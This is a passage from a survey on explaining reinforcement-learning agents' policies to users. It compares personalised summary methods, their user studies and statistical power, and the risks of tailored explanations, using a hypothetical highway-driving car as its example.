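The system tracks the viewer's possible beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of guesses called particles, each of which is one combination of weights. After a demonstration, particles that fit it keep their influence, and the others lose more influence the worse they fit. The system then tests the viewer by showing a new map and asking for the robot's route. If the answer is wrong, the system updates the particles, shows the right route, and picks another demonstration and test aimed at the mistake. The particles can move to new combinations of weights as evidence comes in, whereas PPS can only shift probability among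 the policies on its list.

In a study with 206 people, one group saw a fixed series of demonstrations, a second also took tests and saw the right answers, and a third had the full system. The researchers measured regret, the reward a participant's route would lose compared with the robot's own. Average regret was 0.42 with the fixed series, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full system, which is 43% lower than with the fixed series. Most of the improvement came from the harder of the two tasks. The number of demonstrations and tests was about the same in each group.

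This is the largest of these studies, but it doesn't show that fitting examples to the individual caused the improvement. The group that took tests and saw the right answers did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from practice with corrections, which a team can provide without estimating anyone's beliefs. Participants did not notice the benefit, since they rated their understanding of the robot no higher with the full system.

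### Mistakes that many people share

If most people make the same mistake, a team can correct it without quizzing each person. Solomon and colleagues, for example, countered people's faith in updates with side-by-side clips, without estimating what any one participant believed.

Narayan tried a similar approach with the robots from Lee's study. For each test, she identified the most common misconception behind earlier participants' wrong answers, such as thinking that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps. New participants saw a route based on that misconception and had to explain and correct it. The idea comes from mathematics teaching, where pupils who correct errors in worked examples tend to remember the lesson better.

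It made no significant difference to how well people predicted the robots' routes, either immediately or a day or so later. The groups that explained their reasoning or corrected errors improved slightly between the two tests while the comparison group got slightly worse, but this could easily be chance. There were only 12 to 14 people per group at the start, and Narayan estimates that a study would need 20 to 40. Correcting an error that is common across participants could also confuse someone who doesn't make it.

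A team could prepare one summary for each type of user, rather than one for everyone or one for each person. Saulières describes a method by Soni that collects data from many users, groups the users into types, and learns which explanations work for each type. The system then has to infer a new user's type during the interaction. This requires fewer answers from the new user than a full model of their beliefs would, but someone has to collect the data from earlier users first.

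### Beliefs that are not on the list

PPS works only if its list of candidates includes the true policy and something close to what the user believes. For the rescue robot, the designers could list every order of four tasks. A driving policy has many more habits that people could be wrong about, and twenty habits that the car either has or doesn't have already allow more than a million combinations.

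People also form beliefs that designers would not think of. In the study by Lage and colleagues, the instructions said that the agent on the grid responded only to the colours of the squares, yet some participants thought it was heading for the centre of the screen. Others compared the shapes of the bar charts showing the patients' blood tests. If a passenger believes something that isn't on the list, PPS will attribute the nearest listed belief to them and correct a mistake they haven't made. A team working on highway driving could make this less likely by interviewing passengers about how they expect the car to drive and building the list from their answers.

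A successor to PPS does without the list. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe it in the workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. Their method draws samples from all the rewards a user might believe in and scores each possible example by

P(action | true reward) / average P(action | sampled rewards)

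An example scores highly if the agent's action is likely under the true reward but would surprise the user. For the three highway policies, User A's scores are 0.9 / 0.34 ≈ 2.6 for Example 1 and 0.9 / 0.74 ≈ 1.2 for Example 2. User B's scores are 1.8 and 2.1, so this method would choose the same examples as PPS. The main difference is that this method can cover a continuous range of beliefs and plans a whole sequence of examples together.

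The evidence for this method comes from simulations, including one on a small grid with three goals. Its inventors have not yet tested it on people or compared it with earlier methods of choosing demonstrations. It also needs a description of the task in terms of rewards, whereas PPS works for any policy, even one a programmer wrote by hand.

All these methods have so far been applied to small worlds with a limited number of states. The navigation robot has 400 states and the rescue robot 1,600, and PPS can consider each one as a possible question or example. The highway car's speed and distances vary continuously, so a team would have to divide them into ranges or choose from a sample of recorded states. Users of PPS can also see everything that affects the robot's behaviour. Qian and colleagues leave continuous and partly hidden states to future work.

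Another limitation is that PPS starts with no information about the user, although someone who rides in the car every day would already have answered many of its questions. Gebelli, Lemaignan and colleagues (2025) propose that a robot keep a separate mental model for each user and explain where that model differs from how the robot works. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, store what each user has learned, so that later explanations can refer to familiar ideas and use a suitable level of detail. There seems to be no larger trial of PPS from 2025 or 2026.

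### Mistakes that matter more than others

In PPS, a summary is successful if the user has a correct belief about the agent's policy and can therefore predict what the agent will do. Most research on explaining reinforcement learning has used a similar standard. According to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), earlier studies mainly tested whether people could predict an agent's next action, partly because there are no labelled correct answers against which to compare the agent's decisions.

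Prediction is close to what a passenger needs, but it doesn't show a safety assessor how often the car gets into danger or a developer which version is better.

Even for a passenger, some wrong predictions are much more serious than others. As with a surrogate's fidelity, a belief that agrees with the true policy in 96% of states can still be wrong in every state where the car is behind a driver who is braking hard.

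PPS picks Example 2 for User B because it raises their belief in the truth the most. But the clip also raises their belief in the returner from 0.2 to 0.314, because the returner would overtake just as readily as the real car. Suppose that belief is the dangerous one, because a passenger who expects the car to leave the fast lane may not react when someone speeds up behind it. Example 1 would lower User B's belief in the returner to 0.12 and still raise their belief in the truth to 0.280. A system that weighted each mistaken belief by the harm it could cause might therefore choose Example 1. To set those weights, the team would need to know which decisions the passenger has to make, and a quiz about the car's next move doesn't provide that information.

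## Testing whether a tailored explanation meets the need

Once a team knows which decision a passenger has to make, it can test whether the explanation helps the passenger make it. According to Narayanan and colleagues, people may need a global explanation to judge what an agent can do, choose between agents or decide when to trust one. No single test suits all of these decisions.

### From the need to the test

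The table below lists possible tests for the highway car. The test driver, a new example, rides in the car and has to anticipate its moves.

| Need | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A test driver must anticipate the car | Predict its next ten seconds in situations the explanation did not show | Correct predictions, with errors in dangerous situations counted separately |
| A developer must choose a version | Choose between pairs of versions whose performance the team already knows | Good updates accepted and harmful ones rejected |
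| A developer must find a fault | Find the trigger of a fault that the team has planted | Whether they name the exact trigger, and how sure they are |
| A passenger must know when to intervene | Watch 40 new clips at normal speed, ten of which lead to a crash, and press a button to take over | Crashes prevented, and safe drives interrupted |
| A safety assessor must approve or reject the car | Judge several cars whose crash rates the team knows from long simulations | Wrong approvals and wrong rejections |

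The passenger's test includes 30 safe clips because someone who took over every time would prevent all ten crashes without having learned anything. The team needs to count the assessor's wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately because approving a dangerous car is worse than rejecting a safe one. In each test, the team can work out the right answer by running the simulator, but there was no way to do this for the sepsis patients.

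People may also decide more carefully if they have something to lose. At the end of their study of updates, Solomon and colleagues told participants that their bonus would depend on the score in the next game and asked whether they or the agent should play it. A good measure of success is whether the people who relied on their agents had good ones. The number of people who let the agent play is a worse measure, since a misleading explanation could persuade people to rely on a bad agent. Among participants who had seen the old and new policies where the two policies' scores differed most, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference.

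### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

In the study of updates, people who saw the largest difference were much better at judging harmful updates than people who saw the board they had corrected, but the two groups gave almost the same average satisfaction ratings (4.90 and 4.98).

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, found an even clearer gap between how well people thought they understood a system and how well they did. They asked 149 people to check the decisions of a classifier that flags toxic internet comments. LIME highlighted the ten words in each comment that had most influenced the classifier. After up to 20 minutes, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered 12 questions that tested it. The correlation between their ratings and their test scores was 0.014, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect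 one. People who thought they understood the system also trusted it slightly more (0.204), but trust had almost no relationship with measured understanding (0.029).

The true correlation may be higher, because one rating per person is a crude measure and some test questions were about the interface instead of the classifier. But a team relying on these ratings would have had almost no idea who understood the system.

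A policy summary makes this problem worse because viewers cannot rate what it leaves out. In their paper on disagreement summaries, *I Don't Think So* (2021), Amitai and Amir point out that HIGHLIGHTS can produce similar summaries for agents of very different ability if the agents act alike in the important states. A developer could find both summaries clear and still have no basis for choosing between the agents.

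Replacing ratings with a test solves the problem only if the test involves the decision the user really has to make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn against both ratings and proxy tasks, simplified exercises that stand in for the real decision. Predicting the car's next action is a proxy task for a passenger who has to decide when to take over. Ratings are still useful because people may ignore an explanation they find tedious, but a team should report them alongside the result of the decision test.

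### Three kinds of control group

Suppose passengers who take quizzes and receive personalised clips do better than passengers who only watch a standard summary. The personalisation may have helped, but so may the extra time on the task or the practice at predicting what the car would do. A team needs more than one comparison group to find out which of these helped.

| What the comparison group gets | What the comparison shows | Study |
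|---|---|---|
| A generic explanation | Whether the whole tailored system beats the standard alternative | Amitai and colleagues |
| A generic explanation and the same quizzes | Whether it helps to use people's answers when choosing examples | Qian and colleagues |
| An explanation tailored to somebody else | Whether the explanation has to fit the person | Lage and colleagues, in part |

Amitai and colleagues compared ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS, so their users differed both in the clips they saw and in whether they could ask for them. In the main task, ASQ-IT users watched an average of 30 videos and HIGHLIGHTS users watched 47, so extra viewing does not explain the ASQ-IT group's higher final score. But thinking of a query might help people reason about the fault, whatever clips they get back. A team could check this by showing one person's search results to someone who has not written any queries.

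The shared quizzes in the PPS study rule out practice as an explanation, but PPS might still have picked clips that were more informative for everyone. A team could test this by adding a comparison group in which each person sees the clips that PPS chose for one other participant. Both groups would take the same quizzes and see clips chosen by the same algorithm, so they would differ only in how well the clips fit the person watching them.

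Lage and colleagues came closest to this when they tested each of their two programs on the summary chosen for the other. I-CEE reports a similar test with simulated users who sorted shapes by colour or by form. When Lage and colleagues tested real people, they handed out the two summaries without first finding out how each person reasoned. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test with people learning about a policy.

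A control group that sees clips chosen for somebody else can make personalisation look more valuable than it is. In the earlier PPS example, User A learned most from Example 1 and User B from Example 2. Their average belief in the true policy rises to 0.340 if each sees the right example, but reaches only 0.251 if they swap. If both see Example 1, as in a sensible generic summary, it reaches 0.323. Personalisation beats the swapped examples by 0.089 but the generic summary by only 0.017. The comparison with the generic summary is more relevant to a team deciding whether to build a personalised system, although the comparison with swapped examples does show that fit matters.

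A control group can also differ in ways the researchers did not intend to study. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw no comparison of policies ended up with agents that scored 8.11 on average, compared with 9.77 for people who saw the largest difference. But the first group also could not reject updates. People who saw a random board could, and their agents averaged 9.02, so about half of the apparent benefit disappears when they serve as the fairer control group.

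### What 15 people per group can detect

Qian and colleagues had 15 people in each group. The usual formula for the number of people needed per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With 15 people per group,

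d = √(15.7 / 15) ≈ 1.02

The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups, and a more exact calculation gives about 1.06. This is a very large effect. If tailoring improves scores by one standard deviation, the average person with a tailored explanation scores higher than about 84% of people with a generic one.

Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 15 people per group, the averages would have to differ by about 15 points to be statistically significant. If the true benefit of tailoring is 10 points, most studies of this size will not detect it, and those that do will overestimate it by at least half. On questions about the robots' goals, the PPS group scored 15.4 points higher on one task and 11.5 points higher on the other. These results are promising, but the true benefit could be much smaller.

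To detect an effect of half a standard deviation, a team would need about 63 people per group, or 252 for a tailored group and all three controls. Allowing for three comparisons with the tailored group raises the total to about 336. Having each person try several kinds of explanation reduces the number of people needed, because differences in ability between them matter less. Narayanan and colleagues did this, and never showed anyone the same policy twice so that nobody could reuse what they had learned. A team testing summaries of the highway car would likewise need a different car for each summary a person sees.

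An analysis should not treat repeated answers from one person as if they came from different people. In the main comparison by Solomon and colleagues, 73 people saw the largest difference and 62 saw the original board. Their test compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other, so its statistic could be at most 73 × 62 = 4,526 if each person counted once. They report 24,771, so they must have counted several choices by the same person separately. Those choices are probably related, which makes the evidence weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

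### Dropouts, students and simulated users

Excluding people who fail practice questions limits whom the results apply to. The maze study of decision trees excluded 36 of its 87 recruits this way. Losing people after assigning them to groups can also make a system seem to help when it does not. Suppose 30 people start with a personalised system. If 25 would score 66% and five would score 30%, the average would be 60%. If those five find the quizzes too hard and leave, the average rises to 66% although nobody has learned more. If everyone in the generic group stays, the personalised system looks better than it is. A team should report how many people left each group and when, and try to test those who gave up.

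Many of these studies also recruit people who would never have to make the decision being studied. The main PPS study and the ASQ-IT fault study both relied on students. Amitai and colleagues explain that people recruited online want to finish quickly, so it is hard to motivate them to explore an agent. Students may learn a new interface faster than a safety assessor would, so testing on them could overestimate how well a complicated explanation would work for assessors. But students also lack the assessor's settled beliefs about what makes a car dangerous, so the same test could underestimate the value of correcting those beliefs.

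Simulated users are inexpensive, and researchers can inspect their beliefs directly, which Qian and colleagues give as a reason for using them. Their simulated users learned faster with PPS than with a generic method, but these users learned exactly as PPS assumes. A harder test would include users who learn differently, for example by copying the most similar clip. Simulated users can help a team reject a bad design, but the team needs to test a promising design with real people to find out whether it works.

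### The case against personalisation

Nimmo and colleagues doubt that tailoring explanations to fine differences between people is worthwhile. They examined whether their 149 participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits were related to how much they used the toxicity classifier's explanations, how well they understood the system and how much they trusted it. Only age and openness to new ideas were reliably related to measured understanding, with older and more open participants tending to score lower. A 20-year difference in age corresponded to about one point on a 15-point test. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

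Even the result for openness is doubtful because the short personality questionnaire measures that trait poorly. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they want researchers to examine the needs of larger groups first, such as data scientists and regulators. They also object that users would have to fill in a questionnaire, which may be worthwhile only for a system they use often, and that nobody knows how an explanation for an older person should differ from one for a younger person.

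The study shows how people with different traits coped with the same explanation, but an important limitation is that nobody received a personalised one. Suppose experienced and inexperienced users both score 60% with a bar chart, but inexperienced users would score 80% with text. Experience would then be unrelated to chart scores, yet switching inexperienced users to text would help them. The participants also had little experience of AI, so the results provide little evidence about experts.

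Unlike personality traits, a user's beliefs and task indicate what to include in an explanation. If a passenger has a mistaken belief about lane changes, we can choose a clip that would correct it, but knowing that the passenger is 50 years old and conscientious doesn't help us choose one. An assessor and a passenger need different facts even if their personalities are identical. Nimmo and colleagues accept that people in different roles may need different explanations, so their argument is compatible with tailoring to a task.

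Personalising explanations to users' beliefs has not yet been shown to be worthwhile. One clip shown to everyone may be enough to correct a common misconception, and PPS often failed to identify the belief that researchers had tried to give people. It would be reasonable to tailor the explanation to the task first, then correct common mistakes for everyone, and add quizzes only if people with different beliefs still need different clips.

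### How tailoring can mislead

Winikoff and colleagues warn that an explanation that does not reflect a system's real reasons can be worse than none. A tailored summary can mislead even if every clip in it is genuine. Suppose a passenger asks only about overtaking and sees 12 clips in which the car overtakes safely. The passenger may then trust the car more in general, and so react more slowly when a driver ahead brakes hard.

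People may also stop looking once they feel sure. One ASQ-IT user, choosing among four possible triggers for a fault, was so confident in the third that they never tested the fourth. The third was correct, but the same habit would leave a wrong belief unchallenged. A personalised system could make this more likely if its designers judged it by user satisfaction, because people may prefer clips that confirm what they already believe.

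An average test score can hide this harm. Suppose a passenger answers 12 of 20 questions correctly before seeing a tailored summary and 17 afterwards, but now answers both questions about hard braking wrongly and very confidently. The summary has raised the passenger's score but made them less safe. A test should therefore include hazards that the person did not ask about, record their confidence in each answer, and report confident errors separately. It also needs a group that gets no explanation, so the team can tell whether the summary caused the errors.

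The following checks could reduce the risk, but they are proposals that none of the studies above tested:

- Show everyone a fixed core of safety facts before any tailored material. For the highway car, this would include the known hazards, how often each led to a crash, and the conditions in which nobody should use the car.
- Tell users which hazards their tailored clips left out.
- When a system shows clips that support someone's belief, have it search for an exception too, and report how many drives it searched.
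- Test everyone on the fixed core, whatever their quiz answers suggest they already know.

The checklist by Winikoff and colleagues supports the content of the fixed core, but they did not test whether people given these facts make better decisions. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing people both the board they corrected and the board where the policies differ most. They have not tested this combination either.

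A team could test the fixed core by giving one group six tailored clips and another group three tailored clips plus three about hazards that apply to everyone. Both groups would then take the passenger's takeover test, which would include hazards they had not asked about. Keeping the number of clips the same matters because the core takes up time that tailored clips would otherwise fill. The second group might prevent more crashes in unfamiliar situations but misjudge more of the situations they had asked about, so the team would have to decide beforehand how many extra misjudgments to accept.
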